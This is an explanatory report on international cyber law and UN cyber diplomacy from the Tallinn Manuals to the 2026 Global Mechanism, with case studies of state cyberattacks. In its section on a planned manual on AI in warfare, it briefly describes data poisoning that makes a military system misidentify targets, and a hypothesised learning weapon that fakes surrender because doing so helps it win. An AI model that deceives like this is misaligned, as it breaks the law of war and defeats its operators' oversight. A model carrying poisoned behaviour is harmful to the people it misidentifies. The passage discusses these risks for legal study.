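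Medical systems are better off because humanitarian law gives medical units special protection. The ICRC is developing a "digital emblem", an electronic counterpart of the red cross, to mark these systems. The CCDCOE tested a version of it in a 2025 exercise. The emblem would only mark protection that already exists, so a pension agency could not use it.

### What governments did with the manuals

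Efrony and Shany (2018), in *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examined whether states accepted the Tallinn rules. The two Israeli lawyers studied eleven cyber operations, all of which took place after the first edition appeared. They came to three main conclusions:

- It was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules.
- States' interest in promoting legal certainty in cyberspace was uneven.
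- A growing need to coordinate responses to cyberattacks might lead states to view the rules more favourably.

The study covered only eleven incidents, and public behaviour is an imperfect guide to how governments use the manual. Schmitt and colleagues wrote it mainly for government legal advisers, whose advice normally stays secret. A government could follow a rule without citing it, or cite none because it was undecided. But secret use does little to develop customary law, which depends on what states do and say in public, and the study found little public use of the manual.

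Since then many governments have published national positions, which are statements of how they think international law applies to cyber operations. According to a Council of Europe briefing, some states began as early as 2012, but the number clearly rose from about 2018–2019. In 2021 the last GGE published a collection of contributions from its members' governments. About 30 states had a position by early 2025, and later that year the University of Exeter's *Award-winning cyber law resource has 2025 update* put the figure at 35, plus the African Union and the European Union. The latest count, in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026), is 37.

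That is less than a fifth of the UN's members, though the two unions together have more than 80 members. Coverage is highest among NATO members. ComplexDiscovery reports that 17 of the 32 allies have individual positions and ten more rely on the EU's declaration of November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey have none.

States outside the West that have not published a position often lack the specialists to write one. The Council of Europe briefing attributes the gap to a lack of method and practical guidance, not a lack of interest. The Exeter Centre for International Law and the CCDCOE responded with a guide for governments, the *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, which draws on discussions with 46 states in Addis Ababa, Singapore and Washington in 2024. Thailand, South Korea and New Zealand published positions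 before the final session of the second OEWG in July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. Thailand affirmed that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict.

Nobody is sure how much legal weight these statements carry. Scottish Legal News' *States urged to clarify legal weight of cyber positions* reports on a study recommending that governments say what they intend. Liivoja argues that, at a minimum, the statements help lawyers interpret treaties and count as evidence of what states accept as law. Evidence of what states do is scarcer, because governments keep most of their cyber operations secret.

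The positions show that the manuals influenced the terms of the argument, but not that the manuals changed what any cyber unit did. Britain and the Netherlands disagree over a claim the Tallinn experts made, and governments use distinctions from the commentary when they debate data. This fits Efrony and Shany's third conclusion, since the EU and NATO members that respond jointly to attacks have also published the most.

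Some of the Tallinn experts also tried writing short statements, each about one kind of target or operation, instead of a complete manual. In 2020 Dapo Akande of Oxford University, who had helped to write the second edition, started the Oxford Process with Duncan Hollis and others, with support from Microsoft. The group began with hospitals during the pandemic and went on to vaccine research, elections, information operations and ransomware. More than a hundred international lawyers signed the statement on health care, which holds that states must not conduct operations with serious adverse consequences for essential medical services abroad. Lawyers could sign it whether they thought such an operation breached sovereignty or the ban on intervention, so the group did not have to settle that dispute first.

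Meanwhile the new positions were making the second edition out of date. The CCDCOE decided to sponsor a third, again under Schmitt. It invited experts around the world to use an online tool to suggest changes in light of state practice. Schmitt's reason for the revision, quoted by the University of Reading, is that states are now taking positions on how the law applies. The third edition seems not to have appeared yet, since Liivoja was still working from the second in September 2026. In 2022 Estonia's government started a parallel series of workshops in which officials discuss topics and hypothetical incidents. The Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) describes the workshops as informal discussions between the CCDCOE's members and partners.

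### Objections to law written by experts

Critics often call the manuals Western. The charge fits the first edition well, since the organisers chose people for their expertise and did not try to balance regions. It fits the second less well, because lawyers from China, Belarus, Japan and Thailand helped write it and more than 50 reviewers from every continent read parts of it. Still, a NATO-accredited centre hosted every meeting and an American directed both editions, so a Chinese or Russian official can distrust the manuals without finding an error in them.

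China also objects to part of the substance. EU Cyber Direct, an EU-funded research project, reports that Chinese delegations have continued to argue, as they did in the GGEs, that applying humanitarian law to cyberspace legitimises conflict there. NATO governments reply that humanitarian law limits how a war is fought without approving of the war. Their argument is stronger, because China's objection would also apply to the Geneva Conventions.

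Support for applying humanitarian law is also no longer only Western. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) records that Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Senegal and South Korea were among the 13 states behind a 2024 OEWG working paper on the subject. China and Russia maintained that there was no consensus.

Another complaint is that the experts made law without states, though the experts deny having made any. According to CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* page, the second edition represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO, the centre or any state. Schmitt adds that the experts all agreed that only states can make international law or interpret it with authority. But a manual can still influence governments, because lawyers for a government with no position of its own may simply use it. The Hague Process let states give their views, but in private, so outsiders cannot tell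 which governments asked for which changes.

Boer points out in *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* that any description of existing law describes it as of a particular date, which no consultation can change. The experts of the first edition set out to describe the law as it stood in June 2012. Most national positions came after the second edition, so a reader in 2026 who treats its rules as current law will miss a decade in which governments were unusually active.

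The best defence of the manuals is that they prompted governments to take positions on the law, whether or not the manuals were right. *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, a 2017 article by the American lawyer Rebecca Ingber, credits them with driving states to consider the rules and develop them further. An "interpretation catalyst" is Ingber's term for an event that compels a government to take a position on a legal question. Wright's speech shows that a manual can have this effect even when the government disagrees with it. Large attacks and the UN talks also pushed governments to speak, so the manuals deserve only part of the credit. But the manuals gave officials a definite text to accept or reject, which the UN reports did not.

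### A manual on AI in warfare

Schmitt is now leading a similar project on artificial intelligence with Sean Watts, another of the Tallinn experts. It is based at the Lieber Institute, part of the US Military Academy at West Point. The institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare* page describes the aim as a practical guide for commanders and legal advisers to the law on developing, fielding and using AI in war. Until recently, the project was called the West Point Manual.

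Much of the method comes from the Tallinn Manual. The authors intend to describe existing law, not create any, to record the range of reasonable views instead of promoting one, and to consult outside experts and states. They have added a "red team" to attack the drafts. They have also sought out the industry, and one of the project's partners held a workshop with AI companies in May 2025.

Drafting began in January 2025, and the institute expects the project to extend into 2027. NUS CIL lists the manual for publication in 2028. According to Watts, the project first focused on lethal autonomous weapons and then expanded to other military systems, including software that helps commanders make decisions. AI changes quickly, so the manual's examples may look old by 2028, though the legal rules will probably have changed little.

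The Tallinn disputes returned at the Singapore workshop. Samuel White of the host centre discussed "data poisoning", in which an adversary secretly alters a military system's training data so that the system later misidentifies targets. White argued that existing rules give only partial guidance on whether doing this in peacetime breaches the victim's sovereignty. Another participant, Jonathan Kwik, who is helping to draft the manual, argued that lawyers should examine how a system is designed and trained as well as how an army uses it.

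Some speakers doubted that interpreting old law would be enough. Zhixiong Huang, the Chinese member of the Tallinn 2.0 group, called for a binding treaty on military AI while admitting that divisions among the major powers make one difficult. Dora Velenczei warned that a weapon that learns by trial and error might learn to fake surrender because it helps the weapon win, even though nobody programmed it to do so. The law already forbids killing an enemy by faking surrender, but Velenczei argued that existing principles are not enough to detect this behaviour in a machine before an army deploys it.

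The manual's main limitation for AI agents in general is that it deals with warfare, as its title indicates. It will therefore mostly concern agents that armed forces use, although some of the rules it covers, such as those on state responsibility, also apply in peacetime. Its subject doesn't include a criminal's agent that robs a foreign bank or a company's agent that shuts down a foreign hospital's server by mistake. The Tallinn project was also limited to warfare at first, and its organisers took four more years to publish an edition that covered peacetime.

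## 2016 to 2026: a breakdown, two rival forums and a permanent UN body

### The fifth expert group tries to settle the law

The 2015 experts reached agreement partly by leaving the hardest legal questions vague. The General Assembly then asked a fifth GGE, with 25 members, to study how international law applies to states' use of ICT. The group first met in August 2016, chaired by the German diplomat Karsten Geier, and its talks broke down in June 2017. ESIL's *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* traces the failure to one paragraph of the draft report, on self-defence, countermeasures and international humanitarian law.

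These subjects determine how a state may respond to an attack. For example, a foreign military unit might disable a city's water pumps. If the harm is severe enough to count as an armed attack, the victim may use force in self-defence. If it is less severe but still unlawful, the victim may take countermeasures, such as breaking into the unit's servers to shut them down. If the two countries go to war, humanitarian law limits what each may target.

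Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position*, gave the American reasons for rejecting the draft on the last day of talks. Markoff wanted the report to state clearly that all three bodies of law apply, and thought that leaving this out would send a destabilising signal. Cuba was the only objector on the other side that had published its reasons when Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) appeared. That article, by Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul of the Tallinn project, names Russia and China as the other reported objectors. The table compares Cuba's reasons with the wording of 2015 and the wording that the next GGE accepted in 2021.

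| | GGE report of 2015 | Cuba's objection in 2017 | GGE report of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-defence | An "inherent right" to take lawful measures, without the word self-defence | It would equate malicious use of ICT with an armed attack | The 2015 wording again, plus a call for more study |
| Countermeasures | No mention | States should settle disputes through multilateral bodies, not by acting alone | No mention |
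| Humanitarian law | Four of its principles, but not its name | It would legitimise war in cyberspace | Its name, with a statement that this does not legitimise conflict |

Schmitt and Vihul think all three questions are legally easy, and they are right about two of them. The International Court of Justice has held that the right of self-defence covers any use of force, whatever the weapon. Affirming that right also doesn't make every intrusion an armed attack, which was Cuba's fear. China, Russia and Cuba have all joined a treaty that requires them to check whether new weapons comply with humanitarian law, and it is hard to see why cyber weapons would be exempt.

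Countermeasures are less clear-cut. States can agree on special rules that replace the general ones in one field, as they have for world trade, so they could have ruled out countermeasures in cyberspace. The objectors did not propose this, but Cuba had a practical reason for unease. A country that can't reliably trace attackers gains little from a right to retaliate against them, and a better-equipped country might retaliate against it by mistake.

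Russia and China also worried that the United States would cite these rules when retaliating for cyberattacks, Lewis reports in The Cipher Brief. Both governments remembered the American-led interventions in Serbia and Iraq. Chinese officials said privately that they were reluctant to commit themselves on the law while their cyber forces lagged behind America's. Markoff concluded more harshly that the objectors believed their states were "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends". That goes too far, since the same states still accepted that international law in general applies.

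Lewis also thinks the United States gained little by insisting. The Charter already gives it a right of self-defence, which no expert group could grant or take away. By holding out for detail, it lost a report that included much else the experts had agreed on. According to Lawfare, an American website on law and security, they had language to stop companies from mounting cyberattacks on third parties, including those abroad. They had also come close to declaring it unacceptable to attack critical parts of the domain name system, which directs internet traffic to the right addresses.

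### Two resolutions create two forums

According to APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, the General Assembly adopted only a one-sentence decision in late 2017 to keep the subject on its agenda. Lewis had predicted that Russia would propose an open-ended working group, because many governments disliked leaving the talks to a few experts who met in secret. In 2018 Russia did so, and the United States proposed another GGE.

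According to CFR, an American think tank, the Russian-backed OEWG was to study the existing norms, identify new ones and consider a regular UN dialogue. The American-backed GGE was to study how international law applies and how to promote compliance with existing norms. So each sponsor chose a task that suited its position in the old dispute over whether existing rules were enough.

The United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups* records the arguments on the day of the vote. The American delegate complained that the Russian text would impose a list of unacceptable norms, and other delegates said it distorted the earlier GGE reports it quoted. The Russian delegate called the American text a waste of resources that served narrow Western interests. China's delegate asked whether countries that voted against the OEWG would get "tickets" to attend it.

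The committee approved the Russian text by 109 votes to 45 and the American one by 139 to 11. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 must have voted for both. Indonesia and Singapore did, and argued that the two groups could complement each other. The rivalry therefore mattered most to the sponsors and their closest allies, while many other governments were content with two forums.

In 2020, before either group had finished, Russia proposed a second OEWG to run from 2021 to 2025. The United States and its allies proposed that states wait for both groups' results before deciding on any future work, according to Digital Watch's *Two UN resolutions on OEWG and GGE adopted*. The committee again approved both competing texts.

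### Why both groups reached consensus in 2021

The OEWG finished first, in March 2021, after the pandemic delayed its last session by eight months. Its Swiss chair, Jürg Lauber, got agreement by dividing the text. ICT4Peace's *The OEWG Final Report* (2021) explains that a consensus section held what every state could accept, while a separate chair's summary recorded proposals that lacked universal support. Those proposals could still be adopted later, because the report referred them to the next OEWG, which already existed. Russia, which had proposed both OEWGs, probably also wanted the first to succeed.

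The OEWG mainly widened participation. GGEs of at most 25 members had written the eleven norms, and the Assembly had called on states to be guided by them. Now every UN member could negotiate a text that reaffirmed the norms and the application of international law. In the version that UNODA published, states also listed medical facilities among their examples of critical infrastructure, an obvious choice after the pandemic began. They agreed on principles for helping poorer countries build their cyber defences, and recommended that each state name a point of contact for emergencies.

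The sixth GGE, chaired by the Brazilian diplomat Guilherme Patriota, reached consensus in May. It solved one of the three problems of 2017, humanitarian law, by answering Cuba's objection in the text. The experts named humanitarian law but wrote that it applies only in armed conflict and that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". On the other two problems, they repeated the old wording on self-defence and left countermeasures out.

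Membership may also have helped, since Cuba had a seat in the 2017 group but not in this one. In the OEWG, where Cuba could object, the agreed section does not mention humanitarian law. But Russia and China sat in the GGE and accepted the reference to humanitarian law, so Cuba's absence cannot be the whole explanation.

The GGE also explained what governments should do under each of the eleven norms. On the norm about territory, for instance, the experts wrote that a state should take reasonable steps to end wrongful activity it knows about, but need not monitor every network in the country. That made the norm easier to apply without making it much stricter. In their published report, the experts also welcomed the OEWG's results, so the rival forums ended up endorsing the same norms.

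### What companies and private commissions tried

While governments argued over forums, others proposed their own rules. In February 2017 Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called for a Digital Geneva Convention, a treaty to protect civilians from state cyberattacks in peacetime. Governments would promise not to attack technology companies or critical infrastructure, and to report security flaws to software makers instead of hoarding them. Smith also wanted an independent body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to investigate attacks and name the states behind them.

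No government took up the treaty. Governments were reluctant to support the investigating body partly because, as The Cipher Brief notes, they guard the intelligence that tracing an attack often requires. Microsoft turned to promises that companies could make without governments. In April 2018 it and 33 other firms signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, pledging not to help any government attack innocent civilians or businesses. Amazon, Apple and Google were not among the first signatories.

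The French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in November 2018, a few days after the committee had voted to create two rival groups. It consists of nine principles that governments, companies and campaign groups can endorse, including one against companies hacking back. About 50 governments signed at the start, and the United States joined three years later. Russia and China have not joined. Hundreds of companies have also signed, but no body checks whether supporters follow the principles.

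The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a panel of former officials and technical experts with Dutch government support, worked from 2017 to 2019 and proposed eight norms. The best known forbids attacks on the "public core" of the internet, the systems that keep the whole network running, such as the domain name system. The European Union wrote the idea into its Cybersecurity Act of 2019. In the text agreed by the UN's OEWG in 2021, states expressed concern about attacks on the "general availability or integrity of the Internet", nearly the commission's own phrase. They listed such attacks as a threat but did not add a norm against them to the existing eleven.

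These efforts recovered some of what was lost in the 2017 breakdown. The commission took up the protection of the domain name system, and both the commission and the Paris Call took up the restraint on private hacking. But each proposal needed a government to advance it, and Microsoft's treaty, which would have required the most of governments, got the least support.

### What the second OEWG produced

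Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore chaired the second OEWG, which met from December 2021 to July 2025. Russia invaded Ukraine between its first and second sessions, but states still agreed on three annual reports and a final report.

The most practical result was a global directory of points of contact, which opened on 9 May 2024. Each state can nominate a diplomat and a technical specialist. If a port's cargo system goes down and the attack seems to come from servers in another country, the victim state's contact can look up a counterpart there and ask for help before anyone makes an accusation. The UN secretariat tests the contacts with a "ping" every six months, and it helped run an exercise in March 2025. Taking part is voluntary, and the United Nations' *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (2025) urges governments that have not yet nominated anyone to do so soon.

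The directory is one of eight voluntary confidence-building measures, most of which involve states exchanging views and information. Iran wanted to add unhindered access to the market for secure ICT products. The Netherlands, the United States and others refused, but a softer mention of access to security tools remained as a subject for later talks. Weber (2025) warns in *A Lack of Action in UN Cyber Discussions*, a memo for the German Council on Foreign Relations, that this mention could help Iran, Russia and China argue against Western sanctions.

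The group also drew up a checklist of practical steps for carrying out each of the eleven norms. Britain and Ireland praised it, and most states that spoke about it were in favour. Russia and Iran said that delegates had not discussed it fully, so the final report leaves it to be finished by the Global Mechanism, which was the group's largest result.

### What states cut in July 2025

Gafoor gave delegates three drafts and a final text. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* tracks the changes between versions. The table lists the main cuts and the governments that argued against each proposal.

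| Proposal | Result | Main opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A test for when a cyber operation is a use of force | Cut | Russia, Cuba, Iran |
| New language on humanitarian law | Left out | Russia, China, Cuba, Iran, Belarus |
| Adoption of the norms checklist | Deferred | Russia, Iran |
| A recommendation to compile ideas for new norms | Cut, though the report still says that norms could be added | United States, Canada, Netherlands |
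| A permanent thematic group on international law | Cut | United States, EU, Australia, China |
| A UN fund to help poorer countries | Deferred | United States, with France and Canada urging caution |
| A majority vote when a state objects to a company or campaign group | Rejected | Russia, China, Iran, the African and Arab Groups |

The test for a use of force would have compared a cyber operation's scale and effects with those of a conventional attack. Without it, the question of what counts as a use of force remained as open as it had been in 2013. Delegates also dropped an American concern about malware that a rival plants in critical infrastructure for later use. Lewis wants a new norm to cover such malware.

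The loss on humanitarian law was smaller than it looks, because the final report reprints the GGE's 2021 sentences on the subject and records that states discussed it. But five years of talks and papers from dozens of governments added nothing to those sentences.

Western governments had pressed for more detail on international law since before 2017, yet they helped to block the thematic group that would have discussed it. The American delegation feared that Russia and its partners would use the group to promote a binding treaty. The EU argued that separating law from norms and the other topics would make the work incoherent. Egypt replied that any recommendation from the group would still need consensus. That was a good answer, since the United States could have blocked a treaty proposal at that stage. African and Latin American governments that wanted help in developing their own legal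 positions lost the most.

The report dropped all reference to Russia's draft convention but kept open the possibility of binding obligations "if appropriate". Russia said on the day of adoption that the new body should work on such obligations.

### Success or lowest common denominator?

UN officials judged the outcome generously. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, and Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), wrote in a foreword to the study that Dominioni and Persi Paoli edited that the group had shown that multilateralism "is not a utopian concept". Dominioni and Persi Paoli are more measured. They find the most concrete progress in confidence-building, above all in the directory, and say that disagreement over new norms held back anything more ambitious.

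Joe Devanny (2025), a lecturer at King's College London, argues in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* that the congratulations were excessive. He sees only one clear achievement in twenty years of talks, help for poorer countries' cyber defences, and notes that Britain and the United States are cutting their budgets for that help. He considers the norms self-evident and unenforceable. He also doubts that diplomats speak for their whole governments, since military and intelligence agencies may carry on as before.

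Global Partners Digital's *The OEWG ends and a new UN cybersecurity permanent mechanism is born* (2025) objects to what was given up to reach agreement. The organisation, which campaigns for human rights online, says that the chair removed earlier language reaffirming that international law applies, but the adopted text reaffirms this twice. Its criticism on humanitarian law is better founded, because the chair deleted a reference to a Red Cross and Red Crescent resolution on protecting civilians that could have served as a basis for further talks. It also notes that delegates finished by eleven in the morning on the final day, unusually early for this group, and suggests that they may have settled for the least that everyone could accept.

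Weber puts part of the blame on the West, arguing that Germany and its partners achieved their main aim of stopping a treaty but gained little on law or human rights because they never seriously threatened to let the talks fail. The history of the GGEs makes such a threat doubtful advice, since the United States refused a weak text in 2017 and ended up with none. Weber's other suggestion is more promising. Each year, Western delegations could pick one narrow question, such as whether data counts as a civilian object, and get fifty or more governments to answer it in the plenary. Russia could not veto that, because national statements don't need anyone's consent.

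The favourable and sceptical readings differ mostly in their standards. A permanent body agreed during a war in Europe is a real achievement compared with the collapse of 2017, but the 2025 report adds no prohibitions to the 2015 text. The directory is the result most likely to change what happens in a crisis, though in the summer of 2026 researchers still listed turning it into a working crisis channel as a task for the new body.

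### How the Global Mechanism works

The Global Mechanism runs in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, states meet for one week in plenary and one week in thematic groups. In the fifth year, a review conference can change how the body works but does not decide whether it continues. The chair changes every two years. One thematic group deals with specific threats to ICT security, and the other with helping countries build their defences. Both can draft recommendations, but only the plenary can adopt them, by consensus.

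EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* examines what changes when the forum is permanent. Delegates no longer have to spend time bargaining over what will replace the current group, and they can take up a new technology without waiting for a new mandate. But they lose the deadline that pushed earlier groups to agree, and a review conference several years away may put less pressure on them than a session about to end. The new body also keeps the veto and the disagreement over whether to carry out the existing norms or negotiate a treaty.

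Outsiders can attend the plenary and speak in sessions set aside for them if they have accreditation. Non-governmental organisations that already have consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council need only register. Companies, universities and everyone else go through a longer procedure:

1. The organisation applies to the secretariat during a yearly window.
2. Any state may object. It has to tell the chair, but it does not have to say why.
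3. The chair consults governments informally for up to three months and reports to the next plenary.
4. If all states then agree, they can admit the organisation. If not, it stays out while the chair goes on consulting.

In the first round, states blocked 50 of the 92 applicants. Many of those excluded run networks, respond to attacks or study them, and had contributed to UN cyber talks for years, according to EU Cyber Direct. The chair spoke to the objecting governments, but none withdrew its objection.

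About 40 governments, led by Canada and Chile, had proposed in 2025 that objecting states publish their reasons and that a majority vote settle disputed cases. Defenders of the present rule fairly point out that every government accepted it by consensus, and they say it keeps the talks from becoming politicised. But a state that gives no reason cannot show that it objected to prevent politicisation, and the rule lets it exclude a hospital's security team as easily as a political campaign. The 2025 text containing the rule also encourages states to use their objections "judiciously", which is hard to reconcile with blocking more than half of the applicants.

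### The first plenary and the thematic groups

Egriselda López of El Salvador chaired the first plenary, held in New York on 20–24 July 2026. Delegates adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection, then argued over who had the authority to choose the leaders of the thematic groups. López had named Australia and Egypt for the group on threats, and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the group on building capacity. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary of the meeting, reports that most delegations welcomed the choices, but that Nicaragua and Venezuela were among those who wanted all member states to elect or approve the leaders. A temporary group could let such a dispute lapse when its mandate ended, but this body is permanent, so the way it first settles the question may become the rule for later appointments.

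On threats, delegates spoke most about ransomware, critical infrastructure, states' use of criminal groups as proxies, commercial hacking tools, disinformation, quantum computing and AI. Tonga and Ireland each mentioned a ransomware attack they had suffered. Countries including France, Japan and Brazil said AI multiplies attackers' power by finding software flaws automatically, speeding up attacks, producing convincing phishing messages and deepfakes in bulk, and making hacking easier for people with few resources.

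That goes somewhat further than the United Nations report of 2025, which has a single paragraph on AI and quantum computing. There, states noted that large language models had lowered the barriers to malicious activity and called for AI systems and their training data to be safe and secure. According to Weber, the American delegation treated AI and deepfakes as outside the group's remit during those negotiations. In 2026 some delegations still asked the Global Mechanism not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI, although López co-chairs one of them, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

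The delegates' description treats AI as a tool that attackers use. It covers an agent that a state or criminal group directs at a target, but not one that causes harm against its operator's instructions. EU Cyber Direct comes closer to that second case when it warns that AI is introducing kinds of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct.

The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026. The first group will discuss emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure, an agenda that AI clearly fits. The second will discuss the basic capacities countries need to protect such infrastructure. To prepare, López asked governments to nominate experts for a pool of speakers and circulated guiding questions in November.

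States have not agreed on who else may speak in the groups. Some say the groups are informal and can therefore hear specialists whom a state has kept out of the plenary. Others want the same rules in the groups as in the plenary, because they fear looser rules would weaken the groups' standing as meetings between governments. The 2025 text supports both readings, since it calls for technical experts and other stakeholders to take part but does not define what informality allows. Whatever the groups do in December will probably set the practice at least until the review conference.

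## Did states keep to the norms? The record since 2015

States have reaffirmed the eleven norms in every agreed UN report since 2015. It is harder to find out whether they follow them, because governments carry out cyber operations in secret and nobody inspects them. Three kinds of evidence could show that a norm works:

- **Fewer breaches.** Attacks on protected targets, such as power grids, become rarer while other attacks do not. A fall in attacks of every kind might only mean that defences have improved.
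- **Breaches that states hide or excuse.** A government that defends its act as an exception to a rule confirms the rule, as the International Court of Justice reasoned in 1986. A plain denial is weaker evidence, since saboteurs hide their work anyway.
- **Breaches that others punish.** Governments cite the norm when they accuse the attacker, and the attacker pays a price large enough to matter.

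Breaches of the norms are hard to count. Ruhl, Hollis and colleagues (2020), in *Cyberspace and Geopolitics*, drew on a workshop of about three dozen officials, company experts and academics. They concluded that states reveal too little of what they do for anyone to tell which norms are real and which are only aspirations. Most of the evidence therefore comes from individual attacks that became public.

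### The Ukrainian power grid, December 2015

The General Assembly endorsed the norms in December 2015. On the 23rd of that month, intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reconstructs the attack from interviews with the companies' staff. The intruders had probably stolen passwords in advance. They struck the three companies within 30 minutes of one another, operating the circuit breakers remotely, then erased files and disabled equipment to slow the repairs. They also flooded the companies' phone lines so that customers could not report the outage, according to CFR's *Compromise of a power grid in eastern Ukraine* (2015). Some areas had no power for six hours.

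Ukrainian officials blamed Russia's security services shortly after the attack, according to a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, a power industry body. Western governments took much longer. The European Union imposed sanctions on a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in July 2020, partly over this attack. American prosecutors charged six GRU officers that October, and CISA added the attribution to its alert in July 2021.

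RealClearWorld's *'Drunken Party' Approach to US-Russia Cyber Stability* (2021) notes that Russia denied the charge. Russia was already backing forces in eastern Ukraine, so it might instead have argued that the law of war permitted the attack. But that would have meant admitting both the attack and its own part in the war. The denial is therefore weak evidence of whether Russia felt bound by the norm.

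### WannaCry and NotPetya, 2017

WannaCry was ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. From 12 May 2017 it spread by itself to networks in 150 countries and caused losses of up to $4 billion, according to Ruhl and colleagues. British hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments. That December, the United States and Britain formally blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

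The malware spread with the help of an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. The agency had reportedly used the underlying Windows flaw for years before warning Microsoft. Such a delay is hard to reconcile with the norm encouraging states to report flaws responsibly, although the norm sets no deadline.

NotPetya struck on 27 June 2017, days after the fifth GGE's talks collapsed. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware but permanently destroyed data, and it quickly spread to companies far from Ukraine. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain, the United States and several allies blamed the Russian military, and in March the United States imposed sanctions. Russia again denied responsibility.

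The norm on critical infrastructure covers only intentional damage, so Russia could have called the harm outside Ukraine an accident. It could hardly have said the same about the Ukrainian banks and power companies that the malware hit. Russia denied responsibility, as it had for the blackout, and so did not have to choose an argument.

### Volt Typhoon: access without damage

Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the company and several governments link to the Chinese state. They exposed it in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies said the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water systems and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war. Nobody has publicly shown that it disrupted any of them, and China calls the accusation a fabrication.

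Lewis's proposed norm against planting malware in peacetime is meant to fill a gap in the existing norms, which don't cover preparing for sabotage without carrying it out. Read literally, his norm would miss much of what Volt Typhoon did, because the group mostly used stolen passwords and the administrators' own tools inside its victims' networks. Recorded Future's *Charting China's Climb as a Leading Global Cyber Power* (2023) lists this technique, known as "living off the land", among the habits of Chinese state hackers in general. A workable norm would have to cover access that a state keeps for later sabotage, whatever tools its hackers use.

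An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that such a norm would restrain only the United States, which takes its legal commitments seriously, while its rivals ignored it. It adds that Washington often could not protest a breach without revealing how it had found the malware. The point about protests is strong, but the claim about American restraint is less certain. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, though President Trump denied the story.

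### Poland's energy system, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, ten years after the Ukrainian blackout, attackers struck Poland's energy system during snow and severe cold. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the national emergency response team CERT Polska, compares the campaign to arson. The attackers targeted more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. They damaged control equipment at the farms' grid connections, and the grid operator lost remote control of the farms, which kept generating power. At the plant, they spent a long time inside the network before trying to run malware that erases data, but the plant's security software blocked it.

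In August 2026 the team disclosed another victim, a smaller plant that supplies heat to 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes how the attackers got in through a private mobile network whose settings let any connected device reach any other. They shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system. Staff reacted quickly, so the outage was short and the heating stayed on. Poland suffered less than Ukraine had because its defences worked, so the smaller damage isn't evidence that the attackers held back.

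Experts disagreed about who was responsible. CERT Polska matched the attackers' servers and traffic to a group that analysts link to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the security companies ESET and Dragos had pointed with moderate confidence to a different group. On 13 July 2026 Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 and announced sanctions. Moscow promised an "appropriate response", according to The Express Tribune's *UK targets Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* (2026).

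If that attribution is right, this case is the clearest breach of the norm on critical infrastructure of those described here. Russia was not at war with Poland, the target was energy supply in winter, and the attackers plainly meant to cause destruction.

| Attack | Known damage | Public attribution by Western governments | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian grid, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers without power, some for six hours | Russia; EU sanctions and American charges in 2020 | More than four years |
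| WannaCry, May 2017 | Up to $4 billion | North Korea, December 2017 | Seven months |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | About $10 billion | Russia, February 2018 | Under eight months |
| Volt Typhoon, exposed in 2023 | No known disruption | China, May 2023 | At least four years for the oldest known intrusions |
| Polish energy system, December 2025 | A turbine shut down, control equipment damaged | Russia, July 2026 | Six and a half months |

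### The US–China pledge: the closest thing to an experiment

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised each other that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help others to do so. The pledge was separate from the UN norms and is easier to test than any of them, because it named two governments, one practice and a starting date, and a security company had been counting Chinese intrusions since early 2013.

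FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for its interests. Over nearly three and a half years it found 262 break-ins, 182 of them at American organisations. The number fell by 90 per cent in two years, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), but the fall began more than a year before the pledge.

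| Date | Intrusions by suspected Chinese groups | American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 to early 2014 | High | A company exposes a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013 |
| Mid-2014 | A lasting decline begins | Prosecutors charge five Chinese officers in May 2014 |
| Summer 2015 | The steepest drop | Officials prepare sanctions before Xi's visit |
| 25 September 2015 | Already low | The two presidents announce the pledge |
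| First half of 2016 | No more than ten a month | Sanctions remain possible |

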